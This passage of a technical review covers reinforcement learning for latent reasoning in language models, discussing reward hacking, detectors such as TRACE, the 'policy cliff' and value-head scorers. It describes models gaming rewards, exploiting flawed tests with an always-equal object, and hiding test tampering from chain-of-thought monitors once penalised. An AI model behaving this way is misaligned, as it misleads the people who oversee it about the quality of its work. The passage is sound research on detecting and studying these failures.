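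GRPO can make this problem worse. On the 40% of questions that this model answers by sound reasoning, all its attempts succeed, so their advantages are all zero. It guesses on the rest, and if one of four guesses is right, that guess has an advantage of 1.73, as in the earlier example. The whole training signal therefore comes from guesses, and the model can raise its reward most easily by memorising the correct option for each question.

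Wang, Pham and colleagues studied a real case using logic questions from the American law school admission test. They judged each solution by its *gradient fingerprint*, a compressed record of how the weights would have to change to make it more likely. They sorted the fingerprints into two clusters and had a language model inspect 16 solutions from each to decide which contained the hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered test accuracy slightly, from 45.6% to 44.3%. Fine-tuning the earlier model on correct solutions from the sounder cluster raised it to 53.5%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct solutions gave 48.3%, so about five points of the gain came from removing suspected guesses.

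### What written steps reveal

If a model writes out its steps, a checker can compare them with the problem. It can detect that "60 × 3 × 3" ignores a skipped session, even if the final number is right. A *process reward* scores each step in this way instead of only the answer, but latent thoughts provide no written steps to compare.

Checking the steps does not guarantee a better reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, found that step scores often help to choose among finished solutions. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, because noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. For example, a scorer that adds a point for each correct step also rewards steps that are correct but useless.

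The written chain may also differ from how the model found its answer. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues leaked each answer as the problem's number, some models wrote plausible working and then made an error that produced the leaked answer. Their detection method, TRACE, cuts the written chain off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and measures the average reward at each point. For example, if a model's average reward is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after it has written 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its chain, the area under this curve is 0.30. A model that uses the leaked answer might instead average 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, for an area of 0.90, because its written steps contributed little.

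In one comparison on maths problems, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while a 72-billion-parameter language model reading the full chains levelled off near 0.7. (F1 combines the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. A high area does not always indicate hacking, because a model also needs few steps to solve an easy problem. TRACE therefore uses the untrained model's average area as its threshold, which assumes that this model was not hacking.

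Penalising suspicious chains of thought can make them less informative. Xu recounts an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to tamper with the tests on programming tasks. When the researchers also penalised chains that revealed the tampering, the model solved more tasks honestly, but a monitor almost never caught the remaining cheating because the chains had come to look innocent.

These methods depend on text. As *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* points out, a monitor cannot read a chain of thought when the reasoning takes place in continuous vectors. Even TRACE could not assess a small Qwen model that had learned to skip its written steps. An experimenter could cut off a Coconut model in the same way, after fewer latent thoughts, but an early right answer would be hard to interpret because it could come from a shortcut or from a first thought that already contained most of the calculation.

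### The Policy Cliff

Xu argues that a small error in the reward can completely change the best policy. The argument, published in July 2025, has four premises:

1. In each situation s, every possible next token a has a value Q(s, a). This is the total reward the model can expect if it writes a and makes the best choices from then on.
2. Values change smoothly with the reward. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε, their values never differ by more than ε / (1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.
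3. The best policy chooses only tokens with the highest value.
4. Several tokens often tie for the highest value, because a reward for the right answer does not distinguish between the routes to it.

When tokens tie for the highest reward, even the smallest reward error can make one of them the only best choice. If the m tied tokens were equally likely before, (m − 1)/m of the probability then moves to that token. Suppose a sound solution to the runner's problem takes 30 tokens, multiplying all the numbers takes 10, and both earn a reward of 1. If the designers subtract 0.0003 per token to discourage long answers, the rewards become 0.991 and 0.997, and the best policy always multiplies.

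The jump happens only when the best tokens are tied or nearly tied in value. If the best token leads the next by a gap g, a reward error of up to ε can move each value by up to ε / (1 − γ), so their order cannot change if 2ε / (1 − γ) is less than g. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.5, a reward error below 0.025 cannot reverse the order. Training on final answers often uses γ = 1, which the theorem excludes, but a similar bound holds for texts of limited length, with the maximum number of tokens replacing 1 / (1 − γ).

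A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the best possible policy, while real training stops long before reaching it. Suppose a model starts out choosing each of two routes 50% of the time, and the routes earn rewards of 1 and 1.001. With the simplest form of policy gradient and a step size of 1, the model still chooses the better route only about 62% of the time after 1,000 steps. Xu acknowledges that the analysis doesn't cover how training proceeds and leaves that for future work.

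GRPO makes the cliff steeper, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 1.001 and 1.001, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 would give exactly the same advantages. Once all attempts are correct, a trivial difference can therefore drive training as hard as the difference between right and wrong. (Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens the effect only when the differences are tiny even compared with that constant.)

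Training that stays close to its starting model is less exposed. With a penalty of strength β for moving away, the best policy for a single choice is

π(a) ∝ π_start(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

With β = 0.04, the extra 0.001 of reward shifts a 50:50 split only to 50.6:49.4. If the starting model preferred the sound route by 90 to 10, equal rewards would leave that preference unchanged. This protection disappears as β approaches zero, and it is much weaker in GRPO, where the penalty is weighed against advantages of around 1 instead of a reward difference of 0.001.

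Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. But the bonus also makes the model sometimes choose worse options. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1 and two options are worth 1 and 0.8, the model picks the worse one about 12% of the time.

In a practical test, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model twice with slightly different safety rewards and found large differences on safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts also changed the results considerably. Both findings fit the theory, but they come from comparing individual training runs, which doesn't show how much two runs with identical rewards would differ.

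The theorem also concerns visible choices, because the actions in Xu's model are tokens. Two Coconut models that give the same answers therefore have the same policy, even if one reasons soundly and the other multiplies all the numbers. Whether training produces the first or the second depends on the starting weights, the training data and what the network learns most easily.

### When answer rewards improve the steps

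Higher test scores are weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything about the problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards. Spurious rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had mainly brought out habits the Qwen model already had, such as writing its reasoning as computer code. The share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

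Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 questions from their opening words, which suggests that the models had seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved performance consistently. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward can bring out memorised answers as well as old habits. Both matter for hidden reasoning because Latent-GRPO's experiments on harder problems used the same Qwen model and included MATH-500. Contamination cannot account for all of Latent-GRPO's gain, since SofT-GRPO made the same starting model worse, but a run with random rewards would be a useful control.

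Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answer rewards do tend to improve the steps. They assume that sound reasoning produces the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let p be the share of sound attempts at one problem, s the success rate of sound attempts, and u that of unsound ones. In a large group, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

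(1 − p)(s − u) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts at the same four-option question and guesses in the others, so that p = 0.4, s = 1 and u = 0.25. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of about 0.90 and guesses about −0.60. Lucky guesses still earn a positive advantage, but the unlucky ones outweigh them. This differs from the earlier example, where sound reasoning and guessing never occurred on the same question.

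Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its steps were correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning improved on the starting model. A language model judged the steps, so the result depends on how well that model can recognise faulty reasoning.

Training favours sound reasoning only when s > u. If sound reasoning and a shortcut both succeed on every training problem, s equals u and training favours neither. If careful calculation sometimes goes wrong while the shortcut never does, training favours the shortcut, which fits what happened with the leaked problem numbers. A Coconut model's attempts at a problem share the same latent thoughts, so GRPO can favour sound hidden reasoning only if added noise sometimes changes how the model solves the problem.

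### Learning to predict the evaluator

A model can also learn how its checker works. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven models of up to 32 billion parameters on programming problems with deliberately flawed tests. One flaw let a program pass every comparison with the correct output by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. In the main experiment, the share of tests that the programs passed rose to 86% on the flawed set. On a complete set, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

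At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit those tests. Two other language models graded the replies. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the tests at step 47, and for reasoning about exploits at step 103. It did not begin sustained hacking until about step 164.

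The combined score also predicted hacking before it became frequent. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, those with high scores averaged a rate of 37% twenty steps later. Low-scoring checkpoints that started at 15 to 30% averaged only 25%.

When the researchers switched to the complete tests, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the combined score barely changed. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The complete tests had changed the model's behaviour without removing what it had learned about exploiting the flawed ones.

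The score may partly reflect general programming skill, which a model needs to recognise a bad solution. But removing the related directions from the model's activations reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and programming accuracy only from 61% to 59%, which suggests that the directions carry more than general skill. The experiments cover only programming with known flaws, and the models wrote out their reasoning. Even so, the written chains omitted about a third of the exploit reasoning that direct questions brought out. An internalised policy would not have to put any of this reasoning into text, although scorers that read hidden states might detect it.

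### Lucky guesses in *When Shallow Wins*

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 GSM8K problems. The model solved 305, but they classed 249 of those right answers (82%) as lucky guesses and only 56 as stable. Another 44 answers were wrong but stable, which they call silent failures.

The label depends on a stability score. Sahoo and colleagues ran each problem through the model twice and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations in every layer. The score is

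S = (mean similarity) × (1 − variance of the similarities across layers)

A right answer with S below 0.65 counts as a lucky guess.

Low similarity between a model's activations across runs is a poor sign of guessing. A model that solves the runner's problem by first calculating 180 on one run and 9 on the next could have quite different activations, even though both routes are sound. A model that always multiplies all the numbers is reasoning unsoundly, but it could have nearly identical activations every time and count as stable, because the score measures repeatability. Blind guesses are also unlikely to succeed on GSM8K, where answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice options. If each guess had a 1% chance of success, a model would need about 24,900 attempts to get 249 answers right by luck.

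The published figures also conflict. The paper gives a mean stability of 0.60 but says that the two runs on a problem typically have a similarity of about 0.96 or higher. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so if their mean is 0.96, their variance cannot exceed (1 − 0.96) × (0.96 + 1) ≈ 0.078. The stability score would be at least 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 0.88, which is well above the threshold, so a right answer on such a problem could not count as a lucky guess. The appendix gives a different count again, in which all 305 right answers are lucky guesses and there are no silent failures.

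The 82% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the model guesses. A changed problem, such as the one with the runner's skipped session, would test this more directly.

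## Rewards estimated from hidden states

Suppose a model works through the runner's problem in two latent thoughts. The first holds 180, which is correct, but the second doubles it instead of tripling it, and the model answers 360. The reward is 0 for the whole attempt, so training discourages the correct first thought as much as the wrong second one. Researchers call the problem of dividing credit for a result among the steps that led to it *credit assignment*.

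Written reasoning has this problem too, but a checker can find the line "2 × 180 = 360" and penalise only that. Latent thoughts have no written lines to check, and plain ones also lack the probabilities that GRPO adjusts. Several groups have therefore trained a *latent reward model*, which predicts from hidden states whether the answer will be right. Ideally, its score would fall from perhaps 0.9 after the first thought to 0.1 after the second, showing where the attempt went wrong.

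The scorer has to judge the quality of hidden steps, because rewarding a model just for producing them does not help. *DeepLatent*, a 2026 paper on reasoning about images, describes a trial in which a model earned an extra point whenever it switched into latent mode. The model switched more often and frequently produced several meaningless latent blocks in one response, but its performance did not improve.

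### Six latent thoughts in Qwen

Özeren and Assenmacher tried both an answer reward and a learned scorer on the same model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. They fine-tuned it on 300,000 grade-school problems with solutions written in sentences, then applied Coconut's curriculum in three stages. Each stage replaced one written step with two latent thoughts, and the last also removed any remaining written steps, so the finished model produced six latent thoughts and then the answer.

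Removing 12 tokens per latent thought (half the length of an average step) instead of whole steps lowered pass@1 from 17.9% to 7.5% on GSM8K and from 11.3% to 3.4% on MATH-500. The researchers suspect that this cut steps off in the middle. On the runner's problem, it might leave "60 = 180" without the "3 ×" before it. Training for two epochs per stage instead of one lowered each score by about a point. Further training in the last stage raised the GSM8K score but lowered the MATH-500 score, which may be why the final model scored only 8.5% on MATH-500.

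In tests with 2, 4, 6, 16 and 64 latent thoughts, the finished model did no better with more than six, and its accuracy fell sharply at 64. GRPO therefore cannot improve the model by making its reasoning longer, which is one of the ways it usually helps.

Reinforcement learning used 10,000 mathematics problems, with rewards for the right answer and the right format. The table gives scores in per cent, with the learned scorer in the last row.

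| Model | GSM8K, pass@4 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@4 | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, supervised | 76.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 290 |
| Written steps, then GRPO | 82.5 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 366 |
| Latent thoughts, supervised | 29.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 19 |
| Latent thoughts, then GRPO | 24.1 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 18 |
| Latent thoughts, then value head | 30.1 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 19 |

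GRPO raised the written model's pass@1 on MATH-500 by 16.7 points but the latent model's by only 0.7, or three or four problems out of 500. On GSM8K, the latent model got worse. However, the latent model's training included a penalty of strength 0.64 for moving away from its starting point, while the written model's had none. Such a strong penalty could have prevented some of the improvement.

### A value head, updated and frozen

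The scorer in the last row is a *value head*, a single linear layer that turns a latent thought h into a predicted probability of success:

v(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Özeren and Assenmacher had the latent model answer 20,000 questions, labelled every latent thought in an attempt with that attempt's reward, and fitted w and b to the labels. They then trained the model itself, on other questions, to produce latent thoughts with a high v. They had to keep the head's weights fixed during each of these updates, or the head could learn to predict success for everything.

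In one version they refitted the head after every update, using the rewards from the new attempts. Both the model's loss and the head's loss fluctuated, and accuracy did not improve. In another version they froze the head throughout this phase. The model's loss then fell smoothly, but accuracy still did not improve. They attribute this to the head becoming less accurate as the model changed, and to the model exploiting the head's fixed scores instead of reasoning better.

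The formula makes such reward hacking easy. The value of w · h rises fastest when h moves in the direction of w, which is the same for every question. For example, if w · h + b is −1, the score is 0.27, and a shift along w that adds 3 raises it to 0.88. The same shift raises the score of any other thought, whether or not its answer changes. The training curves are consistent with the model having learned this shift, but they do not show that it did.

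The head may also have learned to recognise easy questions. A Coconut-style model produces only one set of latent thoughts per question, so the head was never trained on both a good and a bad line of thought for the same question. It could predict many rewards from the question alone. Making the thoughts for a hard question look like those for an easy one would then raise the score without solving the hard question.

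Choosing between a frozen head and an updated one means trading a stable target against a faithful one. Suppose a certain kind of thought leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and training makes the model use it everywhere, including on problems where it fails, until its success rate drops to 20%. A frozen head still scores it at 0.9, so training keeps reinforcing it. An updated head lowers the score towards 0.2, and the model then has to learn a different approach. Each update makes the reward more faithful but also changes the objective during training.

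*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar problem in video generation. When a video model was trained against a fixed latent reward model, its scores rose while its image quality declined. Within a few hundred updates, its samples were outside the range the reward model had been trained on, and all of them received high scores. *CoRe* proposes continually refitting the reward model on the generator's newest samples. The fluctuating run with Qwen shows that refitting alone does not guarantee stable training, at least with a linear head and latent thoughts.

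### Choosing among attempts

A scorer can also be useful without further training of the model. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) used one to choose among several attempts by the looped model Huginn. Huginn starts each attempt from a random hidden state, so the same question can produce different sequences of states, called trajectories, and different answers.

The scorer is a two-layer transformer that reads the states from all 32 passes, averaged over the output tokens, and predicts whether a trajectory's answer is right. It was trained on trajectories labelled for correctness, five for each training problem, or 50 for MBPP, a small set of Python programming tasks.

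At test time Huginn makes 20 attempts. A program draws one of them at random and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r is the attempt's score and r_max the highest score among the 20. If it rejects the attempt, it draws again. Take three attempts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a β of 0.1. The acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.002, so the program ends up with the first attempt 73% of the time and the second 27%. This is the same rule as the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied to a finite set of samples.

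The next table gives accuracy in per cent. ROC-AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K variants, and the researchers reused the GSM8K scorer for it.

| Test | Scorer's ROC-AUC | One attempt | Majority vote of 20 | Choice by scorer |
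|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic | – | 26.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 |
| SVAMP | 0.987 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.671 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| MBPP | 0.807 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

A high ROC-AUC does not prove that the scorer can choose well, because this scorer could also get a high score largely by recognising easy problems. A breakdown of the SVAMP results provides a better test. Of 1,000 problems, Huginn got 486 right in every attempt and 454 wrong in every attempt, so the choice of attempt mattered for the other 60. Selection reached 53.9% accuracy in that experiment, which means it picked a right answer on about 53 of the 60, compared with about 31 for random choice. The scorer can therefore distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

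Selection was less useful when the model looped for longer. Reducing the number of passes from 32 to 16 raised the number of SVAMP problems with mixed results from 60 to 136, and accuracy after selection rose to 56.0%. On GSM8K, the same change raised accuracy after selection from 37.8% to 43.4%. Du and colleagues attribute this to attempts becoming less varied as the loop continues.

Hidden reasoning is only part of the scorer's input. The input includes the states at every output token, and the outputs probably contain written reasoning, because Huginn's GSM8K accuracy is close to the score it gets when it writes out its steps. Much of the signal evidently appears as the model writes, since the scorer's ROC-AUC on GSM8K fell from 0.884 to 0.742 when it was given only the states of the first ten tokens.

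Du and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary language models, treating each layer as a step. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 47.3% to 77.6%, compared with 59.8% for a majority vote. These models have no internalised reasoning policy, so the signal does not depend on one.

A scorer trained on one dataset also improved results on others. For example, one trained on CommonsenseQA helped on the mathematics tests, and a single scorer trained on all the data did about as well as the specialised ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the scorer learns patterns of thinking common to different domains, although they do not claim full transfer. A simpler possibility is that the scorer detects whether the model has settled on an answer. In their plots, trajectories that led to right answers lay close together, while those that led to wrong answers were more scattered. A scorer that detects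 this difference could work on both common sense and arithmetic without measuring whether the reasoning is sound.

### The limits of selection

Selection exploits a scorer's errors less than training does, because the model stays the same and its attempts continue to resemble those the scorer was trained on. Choosing one of N attempts also multiplies the probability of any trajectory by at most N, since the trajectory has to be among the N draws. If the scorer badly overrates a trajectory that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, that trajectory will be chosen at most 0.2% of the time when selecting from 20 attempts. Training has no such limit, because every update can make the overrated trajectory more common. When the gradient passes through the scorer itself, as with the value head, training directly pushes the model towards states that the scorer overrates.

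The protection weakens as the number of draws grows. In 10,000 draws, the same trajectory would appear at least once 63% of the time, and a scorer that overrates it would probably choose it. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore treat reward hacking during use as a separate problem from reward hacking during training.

Du and colleagues warn that always taking the highest-scoring attempt would exploit the scorer's mistakes, so their method sometimes accepts lower-scoring ones. But the method beat a single attempt at every β they tried between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, it accepts an attempt that trails the top score by 0.01 with a probability of only 0.00005, so it almost always takes the top one. This suggests that the risk of exploiting the scorer's mistakes was small with 20 attempts.

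Du and colleagues also prove that if no score differs by more than ε from a perfect score of 0 or 1, the accuracy after selection is within √(4ε/β) of what a perfect scorer would achieve under the same rule. Because accuracy cannot vary by more than 1, this guarantee is informative only if ε is below β/4. At a β of 0.1, every score would have to be within 0.025 of perfect. They cite the high ROC-AUC as evidence that ε is small, but ROC-AUC measures ranking, not the largest error.

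Even a perfect scorer could not have helped on the 454 SVAMP problems where every attempt was wrong. The method also needs 20 attempts per question, and nearly all of the time goes to generating them. On GSM8K, Huginn took 39.5 seconds to produce each attempt, and scoring it took 0.08 seconds. Because the labels depend only on the answer, the scorer has the same low fidelity as an answer reward.

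### Several answers from one thought

An answer reward is also noisy. A sound latent thought can lead to a wrong answer because the model samples an unlucky word afterwards, and a poor one can lead to a right answer by luck. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, reduce this noise by holding a thought fixed and sampling several answers from it. Here a "thought" means the whole sequence of latent steps before the answer. The estimated value of thought i is the average reward of its M answers:

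μ̂ᵢ = (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … + rᵢ_M) / M

If the thought leads to a right answer with probability p, and the M answers are independent, the standard error of this average is √(p(1 − p)/M). At p = ½, it is 0.50 with one answer and about 0.18 with eight.

The difference matters when a training program ranks two thoughts. Suppose one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. With one answer each, the better thought scores higher 36% of the time, the worse one scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. Counting a tie as half an error, the error rate is 40%. With eight answers each, it falls to 21%.

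Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on 256 GSM8K problems, with four thoughts per problem. They used up to eight answers for the estimate and another 32 as a reference:

| Answers per thought | Standard error at p = ½ | Ranking errors before reinforcement learning | Ranking errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 38.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 35.1% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 31.5% | 44.5% |
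| 8 | 0.18 | 26.2% | 43.8% |

Sampling more answers per thought helped much less after training, when even eight answers ranked the thoughts only slightly better than chance. Training had made the thoughts for each problem more alike. The standard deviation of their success rates fell from about 0.16 to 0.07, while the noise in an average of eight answers was about 0.08. But ranking mistakes also did less harm. After training, when one answer was used to judge each of four thoughts, the apparent best had a success rate 3.2 percentage points below that of the real best. With eight answers each, the gap was 2.5 points.

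The latent steps are mixtures of word embeddings with Gumbel noise, as in SofT-GRPO, so attempts at the same problem can have different thoughts. In training, the latent steps receive an advantage based on the average reward of the answers generated from that thought, while the words of each answer receive an advantage based on that answer's own reward. An extra loss pulls the model's latent steps towards those of the more successful thoughts.

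The main experiments used two thoughts with four answers each. With only two thoughts, dividing by the spread gives advantages of 1 and −1 however small the difference between their average rewards, so if noise reverses their order, the worse thought gets the advantage of 1. Averaging over answers therefore helps by ranking the thoughts correctly more often, but near the end of training the ranking is correct only slightly more often than chance.

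On Qwen2.5 3B, the method averaged 70.2% over five mathematics and science tests, compared with 69.3% for the latent-reasoning baseline HRPO and 68.5% for GRPO on written reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 75.3% against HRPO's 74.1%, although HRPO was ahead on two of the five tests. With eight answers per problem, two thoughts with four answers each scored 84.5% on GSM8K, while four thoughts with two answers each scored 82.5%. This supports sampling more answers per thought rather than more thoughts, but with 16 answers, four thoughts with four answers each scored best. These comparisons also use the best checkpoint of each run, which favours runs that scored high at one checkpoint by chance.

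The averaging is only one part of the system. Removing the loss that pulls the model towards successful thoughts lowered the GSM8K score by 3.1 points, about as much as replacing the separate thought and answer advantages with ordinary GRPO advantages. The method gives every latent step within a thought the same advantage. In the opening example, several answers from the same pair of thoughts would give a more reliable estimate that the pair was bad, but the method would still penalise the thought that held 180. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues mention RLTT, another 2026 method, as work on dividing the reward among the latent steps of a looped model.

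### A model's own certainty

The scorers so far learn from right and wrong answers. Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, developed for written reasoning, uses none. Its reward is the model's *self-certainty*, calculated from the probabilities that the last hidden state gives for the next token. For one token it is

−(1/V) · Σⱼ log(V · pⱼ)

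where V is the size of the vocabulary and pⱼ the probability of token j. The score for an attempt is the average over its tokens. With a vocabulary of just "180" and "9", probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a certainty of 0.02. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The measure has no upper limit, so a model can always raise it further by becoming more extreme.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues compared two ways of training on self-certainty. The first adjusts the model's weights to increase self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, as the model became more certain without solving problems better. The second, Intuitor, uses GRPO but replaces the answer reward with self-certainty. For example, three attempts with certainties of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 receive advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and training makes the words of the third more likely. Adding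 5 to all three certainties would leave the advantages unchanged, so training does not reward a uniform rise in certainty.

This version trained stably. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached with GRPO using correct answers. But relative scores alone were not enough. When a frozen copy of the original model calculated the certainty, after about 100 updates the policy learned to raise its score by appending another problem that it had already solved. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model calculated its own certainty.

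The results can be set beside those for the value head:

| | Fixed scorer | Scorer that changes with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct maximisation of the score | Value head: smooth training, no gain | Value head: fluctuating training, no gain; self-certainty: early gain, then collapse |
| Score used as a relative weight | Self-certainty: exploited after about 100 updates | Self-certainty: stable training and higher accuracy |

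The experiments in the table differ in too many ways to be a controlled comparison, and only the value head scored latent thoughts. But the table does suggest a test that Özeren and Assenmacher did not run, in which an updated value head would rank several noisy latent attempts at the same problem instead of serving as the objective.

Even the favourable combination can fail. Zhao, Kang and colleagues also used low entropy, another measure of confidence, as the reward in GRPO, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt. When they first applied Intuitor to larger models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 began solving unrelated problems after the one it had been given, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more attempts per problem restored stability. No training setting can make self-certainty a fully faithful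 reward, because a model can be confidently wrong. A model that always multiplies the numbers in the question could answer 540 with near-total certainty even when the runner skips a session.

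## Whether the hidden steps do the reasoning

A scorer that reads latent thoughts can judge a model's reasoning only if the model uses them to reason. A model can produce six vectors before its answer and still work out the answer elsewhere, such as in the layers that process the question. Since late 2025, several research groups have altered latent thoughts to see whether the answers would change, and often they barely did.

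### What it means to use a thought

Suppose the first latent thought appears to hold 180, the runner's distance per session. An experimenter replaces it with the first thought from a problem in which she sprints 80 metres, which holds 240. If the model carries out its second step on the new number, it answers 3 × 240 = 720. This is *causal use*: changing the content of a latent thought changes the answer in the way the supposed reasoning predicts. With x for the original question and "do" for overwriting a value while the rest of the computation runs as usual, the prediction is

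answer(x, do(z₁ ← thought holding 240)) = 720

An answer of 417 would show that the vector affects the answer, but not that it represents the distance per session. If the model still answered 540, either it did not use the number or it had a second copy of 180 elsewhere.

Finding 180 in a latent thought does not show that the model uses it to produce the answer. Multiplying the vector by W may give "180" the highest score even if nothing later in the network uses that number. Better answers do not show this either, because every latent thought gives the network another pass through its layers, and that extra computation can help whatever the vector contains. In the LT-Tuning experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better with empty placeholder tokens than with raw hidden states.

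### How the tests can mislead

| Test | What the experimenter does | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Inserts the thoughts from another problem | The inserted steps may contain the other problem's answer, which the model can simply copy |
| Noise | Inserts or adds random numbers | Weak noise may leave the content readable, and very strong noise may disrupt the rest of the network |
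| Removal | Deletes the thoughts | The model also loses computation, and everything after the gap changes position |
| Zeroing | Sets every number in a thought to 0 | The model has never seen such an input, so it may fail for that reason alone |
| Early stopping | Ends latent mode after fewer thoughts | An unchanged answer shows that the later thoughts are unnecessary, but they may still affect the answer when they run |

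Tests on a single thought can also miss information that the model stores twice. If two thoughts both hold 180, removing just one changes nothing, even though removing both might make the answer wrong.

### Swapped thoughts and planted shortcuts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, to reason with five latent thoughts. They then exchanged the thoughts at random between questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and did the same with written chains. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed, all in per cent:

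| Model | Written steps, accuracy | Written steps, changed | Latent thoughts, accuracy | Latent thoughts, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

The latent thoughts had some effect, since the swap changed 17.9% of the answers on Llama 3 8B. But about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If the thoughts carried reasoning about one question, using them on another should make right answers wrong far more often than it makes wrong answers right.

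The contrast with written steps is probably exaggerated, because a written chain often states or implies its answer. The models had also learned to produce latent thoughts by training on logic puzzles, whereas many MMLU questions require knowledge rather than several steps of reasoning. The swap therefore shows that these models did not need the thoughts on MMLU, but it does not show that Coconut's thoughts never carry reasoning.

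Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models by shifting their hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the smallest shift that made it classify a harmful request as harmless. On Llama 3 8B, shifting the written steps changed the response as intended in 50% of cases, while shifting the latent thoughts did so in 5%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%. These results are weak evidence about reasoning, since a model can refuse a harmful request without intermediate calculation.

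Another of their experiments planted shortcuts in Coconut's training data. When option C was correct in about 75% of the MMLU training questions, Llama 3 8B chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers on a balanced test, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the researchers added passages that hinted at the right answer without stating it. The model trained with these hints scored nearly 100% when tested with them, 13% without them, and almost 0% when the hints pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without hints scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

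Coconut clearly did not prevent the model from learning these shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that latent thoughts encourage them, because the model's reliance on the HotpotQA hints rose sharply after the first epoch, when latent thoughts entered the training. But the model had also seen the hints for longer by then. Training a model on written steps with the same hints, for the same number of epochs, would separate the two explanations.

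### Answers before the first thought

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) chose tasks on which latent reasoning had already shown good results. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K-Aug, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, using Coconut and CODI with six latent thoughts. They then forced each model to answer after zero to five thoughts and recorded when its answer first matched the one it gave after all six. Because an early match could be luck, they also recorded when the answer stopped changing.

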